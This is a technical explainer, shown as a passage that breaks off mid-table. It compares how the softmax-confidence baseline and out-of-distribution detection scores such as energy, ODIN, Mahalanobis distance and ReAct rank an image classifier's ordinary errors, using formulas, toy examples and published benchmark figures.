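# Why out-of-distribution detectors catch a classifier's errors less well than softmax confidence does

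## What is the difference between spotting a wrong answer and spotting an unfamiliar input?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it then assigns one of its labels to any picture it receives. It can give the wrong label to a picture that belongs to one of the classes. If the picture shows something that isn't on the list, every label is wrong. Either kind of mistake can do harm in a hospital or a car, so a well-designed system holds back doubtful predictions and passes them to a person.

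To catch doubtful predictions, the system gives each input a confidence score and rejects the inputs that score low. The simplest score is the probability that the classifier gives its own top answer. Since 2017 researchers have designed many other scores to pick out unfamiliar inputs, but these usually catch ordinary mistakes less well than the simplest score does. Part of the reason is that spotting a wrong answer and spotting an unfamiliar input are different jobs with different tests.

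### From logits to a confidence score

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. For each input the network computes one raw number per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The network predicts the class with the largest p_k, and that value is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy classifier with two classes, ape and bear, as an illustration. Suppose a picture produces a logit of 3 for ape and 1 for bear. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier predicts "ape" with an MSP of 0.88. If the ape logit were 5 instead, the MSP would be 0.98.

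For rejecting inputs, only the order of the MSP scores matters. Wrong answers should score lower than right ones, whatever the exact values. Whether the scores match the real rate of correct answers is a separate question, called calibration. Answers with an MSP of 0.88 are not necessarily right 88% of the time.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe the system as a classifier paired with a selection function, which equals 1 where the system should answer and 0 where it should reply "don't know". Their example is a self-driving car that disengages in good time and alerts the human driver. Using MSP, they picked a rejection threshold from labelled images and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five. With 99.9% probability,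 they could guarantee an error rate of 2% while still answering on almost 60% of the images. A person would have to check the rest.

### Three groups of input

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). The classifier gets some ID inputs right and some wrong, so there are three groups: correctly classified ID inputs, misclassified ID inputs, and OOD inputs. The two tasks sort these groups differently.

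| Task | ID, classified correctly | ID, classified wrongly | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | accept | reject | not in the test |
| OOD detection | accept | accept | reject |

Misclassification detection, which some papers call failure prediction, means ranking a classifier's wrong predictions below its right ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means ranking OOD inputs below in-distribution (ID) inputs, whether or not the classifier labels the ID inputs correctly. A misclassification detector should therefore reject an ID input that the classifier mislabels, while an OOD detector should accept it.

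Classifiers often mislabel familiar inputs. A photograph of a bear half hidden behind a tree is an ordinary picture of a bear, but the visible half may not be enough to tell it from an ape. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most inputs to a deployed system come from classes it was trained on, and that errors on them are widespread. The paper's networks, trained on CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes), mislabelled between about 19% and 27% of the ordinary test images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs has no obvious reason to flag those images.

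"Unfamiliar" also covers several situations. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two of them with driving examples. A driving system may meet a bicycle when "bicycle" was never among its classes. This is a new-class shift, and no available label is right. The system may also drive at night, when familiar kinds of objects look different and its accuracy can be expected to drop. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same. Blurred images and scans from a new hospital are other examples. Under a covariate shift, a right answer exists, and the classifier may well find it.

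New-class shifts can be near or far. For the ape-and-bear classifier, a meerkat is a near case because it is another animal, and a photograph of a house number is a far one. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark suite, separates the two by style. Its near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in what the pictures show, while its far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet, and the far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) equates near with hard and far with easy.

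In most benchmarks, OOD means a new class. A blurred photo of a bear doesn't fit this definition neatly, because it comes from a different distribution but "bear" is still the right answer. The "full-spectrum" tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* count such a picture as ID, so a good detector should accept it. Jaeger and colleagues object to the word "near" because covariate shifts are nearer still. They say these shifts are also arguably more common in practice, but that OOD detection papers mostly don't test on them.

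### Eight images and four measurements

Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier receives eight pictures. Six show apes or bears, and it gets two of those wrong. The remaining two pictures are novel because they show neither animal. The scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| MSP | Picture |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | ID, correct |
| 0.95 | ID, correct |
| 0.90 | ID, correct |
| 0.80 | OOD (meerkat) |
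| 0.70 | ID, wrong |
| 0.60 | ID, correct |
| 0.55 | ID, wrong |
| 0.50 | OOD (house number) |

The most common measure of a ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen input that should be accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen input that should be rejected. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

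For misclassification detection, we compare each of the four correctly classified pictures with each of the two misclassified ones, which makes eight pairs. The correctly classified picture has the higher score in seven of them. In the remaining pair, it scores 0.60 and the misclassified picture scores 0.70. The error AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%.

The OOD AUROC compares each of the six ID pictures with each of the two novel ones, which makes twelve pairs. All six ID pictures score higher than the house number, but only three score higher than the meerkat, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 75%. In two of the three lost pairs, the ID picture that scores below the meerkat is one the classifier got wrong. The AUROC therefore penalizes MSP for giving low scores to two wrong answers, although anyone who only wanted right answers would want both rejected.

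A second measure, FPR95, uses a single threshold, set so that the system accepts 95% of the inputs it should accept. FPR95 is the share of the inputs it should reject that it still accepts at that threshold. With so few pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all of those it should. Accepting all four correct pictures requires a threshold of 0.60, which lets in one of the two errors. Accepting all six ID pictures requires a threshold of 0.55, which lets in the meerkat. FPR95 is 50% for both tasks.

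Both of these measures show how well a score ranks inputs, but not how many errors remain after the system rejects some of them. The risk-coverage curve shows this by plotting selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, against coverage, the share of inputs accepted. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot one curve for a CIFAR-100 network whose predictions are ranked by MSP. The network misclassifies 29% of the images if it must answer on all of them, and about 6% of those it accepts if it may reject the least confident half.

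The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. If we accept the six ID pictures one at a time from the top, the first three are right, so the risk stays at 0. The fourth is wrong, which raises the risk to 1/4. The risk is 1/5 after the fifth and 2/6 after the sixth. The average of 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 and 2/6 is about 0.131, which many papers would multiply by 1,000 and report as 131. A perfect ranking, with both errors at the bottom, would score 0.089, and a random order would average 0.333. Even a perfect ranking can't reach zero here because the classifier's two mistakes still count at full coverage, so AURC reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of the score. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) calls AURC the foremost metric for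 classifiers that can abstain.

### One baseline for both tasks

The two tasks entered deep learning together in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed MSP as a baseline for both. Hendrycks and Gimpel worried that a medical diagnosis model might keep classifying with high confidence when it should flag hard cases for a doctor. They found on images, text and speech that correct predictions tend to have a higher MSP than either wrong predictions or predictions on OOD inputs. The table covers four of their classifiers, including one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one trained on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative.

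| Training data | Test error | Error AUROC | OOD AUROC | Average MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 96% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 90% | 66% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 82% | 94% | 74% |

The OOD inputs were scene photographs and random noise for the two CIFAR networks; unfamiliar characters, photographs and noise for MNIST; and other kinds of review for IMDB. These were mostly easy cases. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave weblogs, which read rather like newspapers, to a network that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, the OOD AUROC was only 61%.

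The last column shows why MSP should not be read as the probability that an answer is right. On MNIST, wrong answers had an average MSP of 86%, and random noise got 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small difference in logits into a large one in probability. Correct answers scored even higher, so MSP was still useful for ranking them above errors and noise.

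Their paper is not quite consistent about which images make up the ID side in OOD detection. In one passage it is the correctly classified test images, and in another it is all test images. With the eight pictures above, dropping the two ID errors would raise the OOD AUROC from 75% to 87.5% without any change to the scores.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a rival to their own baseline, MSP. They attached a second network to the classifier to reconstruct its input, then trained a small module on top to tell clean inputs from noisy ones. In one test, adding background noise such as traffic or restaurant chatter raised a speech network's frame error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. This is a clear early example of inputs becoming unfamiliar with almost no increase in errors, and it left MSP with little signal. Across the noisy recordings and a set of Chinese speech, MSP's OOD AUROC averaged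 80%, against 97% for the module. The results reported for the module also set a pattern, since all of them were for detecting unusual inputs and none were for detecting mistakes.

### How the two lines of research separated

Later work mostly took up one half of the paper or the other. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) addressed the OOD half. Its method, ODIN, rescales the softmax and slightly alters the image before scoring it. With a CIFAR-10 network and shrunken ImageNet pictures as the OOD set, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3%. Liang, Li and Srikant said that classifying the ID images correctly was equally important, but that this was easily done by running each accepted image through the original network. That step gives the image a label but doesn't assess whether the label is right. The same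 type of network, trained on CIFAR-100, mislabelled 22.37% of ordinary test images, and the OOD test counted all of those as images the detector should accept.

Researchers in selective classification and failure prediction took on the other task, spotting wrong answers. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), for instance, introduced ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. When that estimate is low, the classifier is probably wrong.

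Surveys reinforced the division between detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) groups five related fields, including anomaly detection and open-set recognition, under one framework, but misclassification detection is not among them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists maximum softmax probability (MSP) as an OOD method alongside ODIN, even though Hendrycks, who co-wrote the survey, had proposed MSP for detecting both errors and OOD inputs.

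Jaeger and colleagues found the split odd, because papers on both sides tend to begin by claiming that their method will catch a classifier's failures before they do harm. But the OOD papers then test whether a score matches an "outlier" label, which ignores whether the classifier was right. That test rates a score higher for accepting familiar images, even those the classifier has mislabelled. Four years later, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) still describes two research communities with separate benchmarks and algorithms, and says most papers treat the two problems as independent.

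## How do the softmax baseline and its rivals turn a network's output into a score?

Most of these scores need only a trained classifier, so engineers can swap one for another without retraining. The scores differ mainly in where they start in the network. The network's earlier layers reduce a picture to a list of numbers called features, h. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights, W, and adds one constant per class, b, to give the logits z = Wh + b. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

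The last layer and the softmax both lose information. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) used a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, which the last layer reduces to ten logits. The features can therefore move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. The softmax loses only one dimension, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that a score built on logits or probabilities misses the information in those lost directions. A score built on features alone doesn't use the weights that separate the classes.

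### Scores from the probabilities: MSP and entropy

A little algebra shows what MSP, the baseline for both tasks, responds to. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_max), where z_max is the largest logit, gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_max − z_k))),

where the sum runs over every class except the predicted one. Only the gaps below the top logit matter, and small gaps matter far more than large ones. A class one unit behind adds 0.37 to the denominator, while a class ten units behind adds 0.00005. MSP is mostly a measure of how close the nearest rivals are.

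Softmax entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

The entropy H of the softmax output is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share, so the confidence score is −H. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution. With K classes, this equals log K − H, so it ranks inputs exactly as −H does. They found that its results were highly correlated with those of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) treats MSP and entropy as the two natural scores for catching errors.

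With two classes, MSP and negative entropy (−H) always rank pictures in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. Suppose a four-class network gives one picture the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and another (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). MSP is higher for the second picture, but −H is higher for the first, whose entropy is 0.69 against 1.18. The first picture has lower entropy because the network rules out two classes, even though it gives the other two equal probability.

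### Scores from the logits: maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit is z_max. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced it as a baseline for multi-label classifiers, which can give one photograph several labels, such as "person" and "dog". These networks turn each logit into a separate probability, so the probabilities need not sum to one and MSP has no direct equivalent.

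*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues for using the maximum logit on ordinary classifiers too. MSP becomes less reliable for OOD detection as the number of classes grows, because more of them resemble each other. Given a clear photograph of a dog, a classifier may split its probability between two similar breeds and produce a low MSP, even though it was trained on thousands of dogs. The maximum logit can stay high for that photograph, which helps an OOD detector treat it as in-distribution. But the classifier may well have picked the wrong breed, and a high score would hide that error.

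Energy, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits. The name and the sign come from physics, where low energy means a likely state. Liu and colleagues define the energy as minus the quantity below and use its negative as the score, so that familiar inputs score high:

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

This function, the log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of the maximum. It lies between z_max and z_max + log K, and it almost equals z_max when one logit is much larger than the others. Energy and the maximum logit therefore usually rank inputs similarly.

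Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three scores fit together:

log MSP = z_max − log-sum-exp.

The logarithm of MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score. Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms by that constant, so it cancels in the subtraction. Liu and colleagues consider this a defect because both terms tend to be large for ID inputs, and subtracting one from the other removes a useful sign that an input is familiar. In their example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number have almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The subtraction helps find errors, though, because it leaves only the gaps between the classes' logits.

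Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using energy. If exp(z_k) represents, up to a fixed factor, how common inputs like this one are within class k, then the sum over classes represents how common the input is overall, and rare inputs should get low scores. But the usual training loss, −log p_y for the true class y, depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Liu and colleagues reply that training still tends to push the score up on ID data. The algebra partly supports this, because a small training step taken directly on the logits raises the log-sum-exp whenever the true class already has the highest probability and that probability is below 1. This tendency doesn't make the score a measured density, though.

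### ODIN: a high temperature and a nudge

ODIN changes MSP in two ways, both meant to separate OOD images from ID ones. It first divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = max over k of exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

At T = 1 this is MSP. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000, at which the probabilities are almost equal and only tiny differences remain. To see what those differences measure, we can use the approximation exp(u) ≈ 1 + u, which holds when u is small. It gives

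S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T),

where z_mean is the average logit. At a high temperature, then, ODIN without its second step ranks inputs by the largest logit minus the mean logit. Like MSP, this doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount. What it loses is the special weight that MSP gives to close rivals. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, suppose the runner-up climbs from ten units behind the winner to level with it. The prediction has become a toss-up, but the mean has risen by only 0.01, and so the score falls by only 0.01.

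Liang and colleagues chose a high temperature deliberately. They noticed that the logits below the largest one are more spread out for ID images than for OOD images. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the "cat" logit was close to the "dog" logit, while the logits for vehicles were far below. When an OOD image had one large logit, the rest tended to be bunched together. At a moderate temperature, the uneven spread lowers the dog's softmax score, and a high temperature removes that effect. Removing it makes sense for recognizing a familiar kind of picture, since dogs normally look rather like cats, but it makes less sense for judging whether "dog" is the right answer.

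ODIN's second step nudges each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the score, and ε is the size of the nudge. The nudge raises log S by approximately ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same softmax score, so the nudge widens the gap between ID and OOD scores.

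To choose T and ε, they held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and picked the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on those images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that engineers often have no such images in advance. The tuning also selects settings only by how well they separate OOD images from ID ones, without measuring how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

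### Two pictures with three classes

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into apes, bears and zebras. It outputs the logits (10, 9, 0) for picture A and (5, 0, 0) for picture B, so it labels both as apes.

| Score | Picture A | Picture B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.73 | 0.99 | B |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.58 | 0.08 | B |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 | A |
| Energy | 10.31 | 5.01 | A |
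| Largest logit minus mean | 3.67 | 3.33 | A |
| Softmax at T = 1,000 | 0.33455 | 0.33445 | A |

If the probabilities are about right, the classifier is wrong on about 27% of pictures like A and about 1% of pictures like B, so a system that can send only one of the two to a person should send A. Of the three scores most often compared, MSP, energy and ODIN, only MSP ranks A as more doubtful than B. Entropy, which is computed from the same probabilities as MSP, gives the same ranking.

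The other scores reflect a real difference, since A has strong evidence for two of the three classes and B has only moderate evidence for one. If one of the two pictures shows an animal that isn't on the list, it could easily be B.

Subtracting 6 from each of A's logits gives (4, 3, −6) and leaves the classifier's probabilities for A unchanged, so MSP is still 0.73. The largest logit minus the mean is also still 3.67. But the maximum logit falls to 4 and energy to 4.31, so both now rank A below B.

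### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues worked with features instead of logits. They wanted one score that would detect both OOD inputs and adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. They objected to softmax confidence because it is high far from the boundary between classes, even for inputs that are also far from all the training data.

Their method computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class c is

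d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The squared Mahalanobis distance is an ordinary squared distance, except that differences count for less in directions where the features vary a lot. The confidence score is minus the smallest such distance from the input's features to a class average, so an input close to any class average gets a high score.

The full method also nudges the pixels, much as ODIN does, and takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers. A small model learns the weights from validation samples. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, used only the last layer of features, because tuning the weights requires OOD samples.

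The smallest distance leaves out how far away the second-nearest class is. Lee and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud of features, with the same Σ for every class. If the classes are equally common, this model implies a probability for each class:

P(class c | h) = exp(−d_c²/2) / (exp(−d₁²/2) + … + exp(−d_K²/2)).

This is a softmax with −d_c²/2 in place of the logits. In a classifier with two classes, an input with squared distances of 4 and 4.2 lies almost midway between them, and the formula gives its nearest class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.52. An input with squared distances of 9 and 40 is a rather unusual member of its class, but the other class is so far away that the probability is almost exactly 1. The Mahalanobis scores are −4 and −9, so the first input gets the higher confidence even though its class is much less certain.

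The distances to the classes show when an input is about equally close to two of them. Lee and colleagues even classified inputs by picking the nearest class, and this was about as accurate as softmax. But the score uses only the distance to the nearest class.

Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets that show that, even when the only aim is to detect OOD inputs, the better score depends on where those inputs lie. In the first, the OOD points lay far from both the ID points and the class boundary. A score based on distance to the nearest training point reached an AUROC of 100%, while MSP got 0%. In the second, the OOD points lay close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points, and MSP reached 100% while the distance score got 32.5%. Misclassified inputs are more like the second case, because they often lie near a boundary and among familiar examples.

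### Feature norm and GradNorm

The feature norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the features, ‖h‖₁ = |h₁| + |h₂| + …. Xia and Bouganis took it from the analysis behind GradNorm and used it as an extra signal for OOD inputs, which tend to produce weaker features overall. They did not expect it to find errors, because it doesn't use the last layer, where the network decides between classes. Two pictures can have equally strong features even if one clearly shows a bear and the other could show a bear or an ape.

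Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, arrived at GradNorm by a less direct route. They measured how far the softmax output is from uniform, using the divergence KL(u ‖ p), where u gives every class the probability 1/K. They then asked how strongly that divergence would respond to small changes in the network's weights, and used the size of the gradient as an OOD score. They expected it to be larger for ID inputs. Gradients from the last layer's weights alone worked best, and for that layer we can work out the score by hand. The gradient for the weight that links feature i to class k is h_i × (p_k − 1/K). Adding up the absolute values gives a product:

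GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ × (|p₁ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|).

The first factor is the feature norm. The second measures how uneven the probabilities are, and with many classes it hardly falls when two classes tie. With 1,000 classes, it is 1.998 if one class has all the probability and 1.996 if two classes have half each. The tied prediction is right half the time, yet its score is only about 0.1% lower, which a slightly larger feature norm easily outweighs. With three classes the second factor is more useful, at 0.80 for picture A and 1.31 for picture B, but A would still score higher if its feature norm were more than about 1.64 times B's.

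Huang and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the uniform distribution with one that puts all the probability on the predicted class. The same algebra turns its second factor into 2 × (1 − MSP). This version did much worse at OOD detection. On one set of scene photographs, its FPR95 was 48 percentage points higher. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a small value now means confidence, but the larger features of ID inputs raise the value.

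### Residual and ViM

The residual is meant to detect features that point in an unusual direction. Wang and colleagues first shift the features so that the constants b disappear from the formula for the logits. They then find the main directions in which the training features vary, which together span the principal subspace. Any feature vector is the sum of a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it, and the residual is the length of the second part, ‖h_⊥‖. A large residual suggests an OOD input.

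The residual score can detect changes that don't affect the logits. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered images heavily, mostly along feature directions that the last layer cancels out. The altered images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier's confidence stayed high. MSP, energy and maximum logit cannot detect such a change. However, the residual contains no information about which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues blame this for its weaker results on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals that differ subtly from the training classes.

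ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the logits and the residual h_⊥ in one OOD score. It adds an imaginary class whose logit is α‖h_⊥‖. The constant α scales the residual so that, on the training data, this logit is on average as large as the largest real one. The OOD score is the probability that softmax then gives to the imaginary class. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still defines ViM this way.

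Written as a confidence score, ViM ranks inputs by

log-sum-exp of the real logits − α‖h_⊥‖.

ViM's score is the energy score with a penalty for unusual features. It therefore uses the logits, but only in a form that doesn't show whether two classes, such as ape and bear, are tied. Picture A starts with an advantage of 5.30 over picture B, and B can overtake it only if A's scaled residual exceeds B's by more than that.

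### ReAct: clipping the features first

ReAct isn't a score of its own. It changes the features before another score uses them. Sun, Guo and Li compared the features of ImageNet pictures with those of OOD pictures and found that OOD pictures set off a few features very strongly. These spikes can push up a logit and make the network overconfident. ReAct caps every feature at a limit c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c).

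The last layer then computes new logits from the capped features, and the detector scores them, using energy by default. Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of the feature values on ID data fall below it. On a network trained on ImageNet, capping the features cut the energy score's FPR95, averaged over four OOD datasets, from 58% to 31%. ReAct also works with MSP, but it reduced FPR95 by less, from 67% to 58%.

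Capping discards the size of the strongest features, which carries some information about the class. When the ImageNet network also used the capped features to choose its labels, its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, and to 67.1% with a lower cap at the 65th percentile. Sun and colleagues suggest using the original features to choose the label, which fully restores the accuracy. But the label and the confidence score then come from different sets of logits, which may have different top classes.

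### Two methods that change the training

Outlier Exposure and LogitNorm change how the classifier is trained, so they can change its predictions as well as its confidence. The trained classifier is usually still scored with MSP.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published Outlier Exposure in 2019 as a way to improve OOD detection. It needs a second collection of pictures that belong to none of the classes. On ordinary training pictures the loss is the usual −log p_y. On the outliers, the network has to spread its probability evenly, as Salehi and colleagues describe in their survey. The combined loss is

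average of −log p_y over ID pictures + λ × average of −(1/K)(log p₁ + … + log p_K) over outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. That part is smallest when every class gets 1/K. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the outliers came from a huge collection of small web images, from which they had removed everything in the CIFAR datasets. Outlier Exposure cut the average FPR95 of MSP on a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to under 9%.

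Liu and colleagues proposed a similar method for the energy score. Their loss penalizes ID pictures whose energy score is below one margin and outliers whose score is above another. Every ID picture gets the same target, whether it clearly shows a bear or could be mistaken for an ape. The new term in Outlier Exposure doesn't distinguish clear pictures from ambiguous ones either, because it applies only to outliers. Neither method adds anything that teaches the network to give its own mistakes a lower score.

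LogitNorm, by Wei and colleagues, needs no outliers. Zhu and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing overconfidence on OOD inputs. During training it divides the logits by their overall length, ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_K²), and by a fixed temperature τ:

loss = −log softmax(z / (τ‖z‖))_y.

Under the ordinary loss, a network can keep lowering its loss on a picture it already classifies correctly by scaling up all its logits. Going from (5, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 0), for example, raises MSP from 0.987 to 0.9999. LogitNorm prevents this, because both sets of logits become (1, 0, 0) after the division. Picture A's logits become (0.74, 0.67, 0), and the network can reduce the loss only by changing their proportions, for instance by moving "ape" further ahead of "bear".

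## How much worse do OOD scores rank a classifier's ordinary errors?

The formulas suggest that OOD scores should find a classifier's errors less well than MSP does, and experiments support this. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, energy and maximum logit trail MSP by about 3 to 8 points of error AUROC, and ODIN trails it by about 7 to 18. The gap depends heavily on the network. Methods that retrain the classifier give more mixed results, and in one benchmark Outlier Exposure did better than MSP did on a normally trained network.

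### The same errors, ranked by different scores

Those figures come from Zhu and colleagues, who started by studying calibration. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), first presented at a conference in 2022, covers training methods that bring a network's confidence closer to its real accuracy. Most of these methods made errors harder to find. For example, label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, lowered the error AUROC of one CIFAR-10 network from 90.76% to 81.89%. The group added OOD detectors only in the paper's 2024 extension.

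For the extension, Zhu and colleagues trained three kinds of network three times each and averaged the results. Maximum logit, energy, ReAct and ODIN did not change the CIFAR-100 networks' predicted labels, so all four scores were tested on the same errors. LogitNorm and Outlier Exposure required new networks, which made different errors. The table gives error AUROC on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Method | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
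|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.91 | 88.50 | 86.20 |
| Maximum logit | 77.73 | 85.62 | 79.14 |
| Energy | 76.80 | 85.05 | 78.03 |
| ReAct | 74.87 | 85.43 | 68.05 |
| ODIN | 68.95 | 81.02 | 75.71 |
| LogitNorm (retrained) | 79.56 | 82.23 | 78.14 |
| Outlier Exposure (retrained) | 83.81 | 86.36 | 84.25 |

If we pick one image that ResNet110 labelled correctly and one that it got wrong, MSP ranks the two in the wrong order about 15% of the time, energy about 23% and ODIN about 31%.

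ResNet110 mislabelled about 2,670 of the 10,000 test images. At the FPR95 threshold, the system accepts about 1,750 of those errors with MSP, 1,960 with energy and 2,170 with ReAct. MSP is the best of these scores, but it still accepts almost two-thirds of the errors, so it isn't a good safeguard at that threshold.

The network matters almost as much as the score. Energy is about 8 points behind MSP on ResNet110 and DenseNet but only 3.5 behind on WideResNet. WideResNet was also the most accurate network, though three networks are too few to show that accuracy is the reason. ReAct varies even more, trailing MSP by 3 points on WideResNet and by 18 on DenseNet, where it comes last.

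On CIFAR-10, some OOD methods had nearly the same error AUROC as MSP. On WideResNet, MSP reached 93.14%, Outlier Exposure 93.09% and ReAct 92.16%. On ResNet110, MSP reached 90.13% and Outlier Exposure 90.02%. MSP's results had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between training runs, so the two Outlier Exposure results are ties. ODIN did much worse on WideResNet, at 74.70%. Across both datasets and all three networks, none of the six OOD methods had a higher error AUROC than MSP.

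Zhu and colleagues also trained two networks on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with 70.20% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 76.14%. In their chart of the results, the OOD methods again did worse than MSP.

The same scores did beat MSP at OOD detection, which they were designed for. Zhu and colleagues tested the CIFAR networks against six OOD datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes. This table gives the change in AUROC, in percentage points, when energy replaces MSP on the CIFAR-100 networks.

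| Network | OOD AUROC | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | +2.2 | −8.1 |
| WideResNet | +1.9 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet | +4.1 | −8.2 |

LogitNorm did better on ResNet110, gaining 8.3 points of AUROC on OOD detection and losing 5.4 on error detection. ODIN had the most lopsided result, gaining 1.0 point and losing 18.4 on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. AUROC understates ODIN's improvement in OOD detection there, because ODIN also cut the share of OOD images accepted at the FPR95 threshold from 41% to 27%. Still, anyone who adopted ODIN for its OOD results would have had a much worse detector of ordinary errors.

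### Errors, similar classes and dissimilar classes

The conflict was already visible in 2021, when *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, revised 2023) compared ten methods with MSP and measured error detection, near-OOD detection and far-OOD detection separately.

CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 families of five, such as five kinds of flower. Kim and colleagues trained on two classes from each family, a set they call CIFAR-40, and used the other three as near-OOD images. The far sets were house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise. They did much the same with ImageNet, training on 200 classes and using a tree of word meanings to find 200 related classes for the near set. The far sets there were images of food, objects and places.

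Kim and colleagues tuned the OOD methods on images that didn't overlap with the OOD test sets. This is fairer than ODIN's original tuning, but they still tuned only for OOD detection.

The next table covers MSP and six of the ten methods. Error detection is AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. Near and far are OOD AUROC in percent, so higher is better. The far columns average the real-image sets and leave out random noise, because one method's AUROC on noise had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. OpenMax adjusts the softmax output to leave some probability for an unknown class.

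| Method | CIFAR-40 errors | Near | Far | ImageNet-200 errors | Near | Far |
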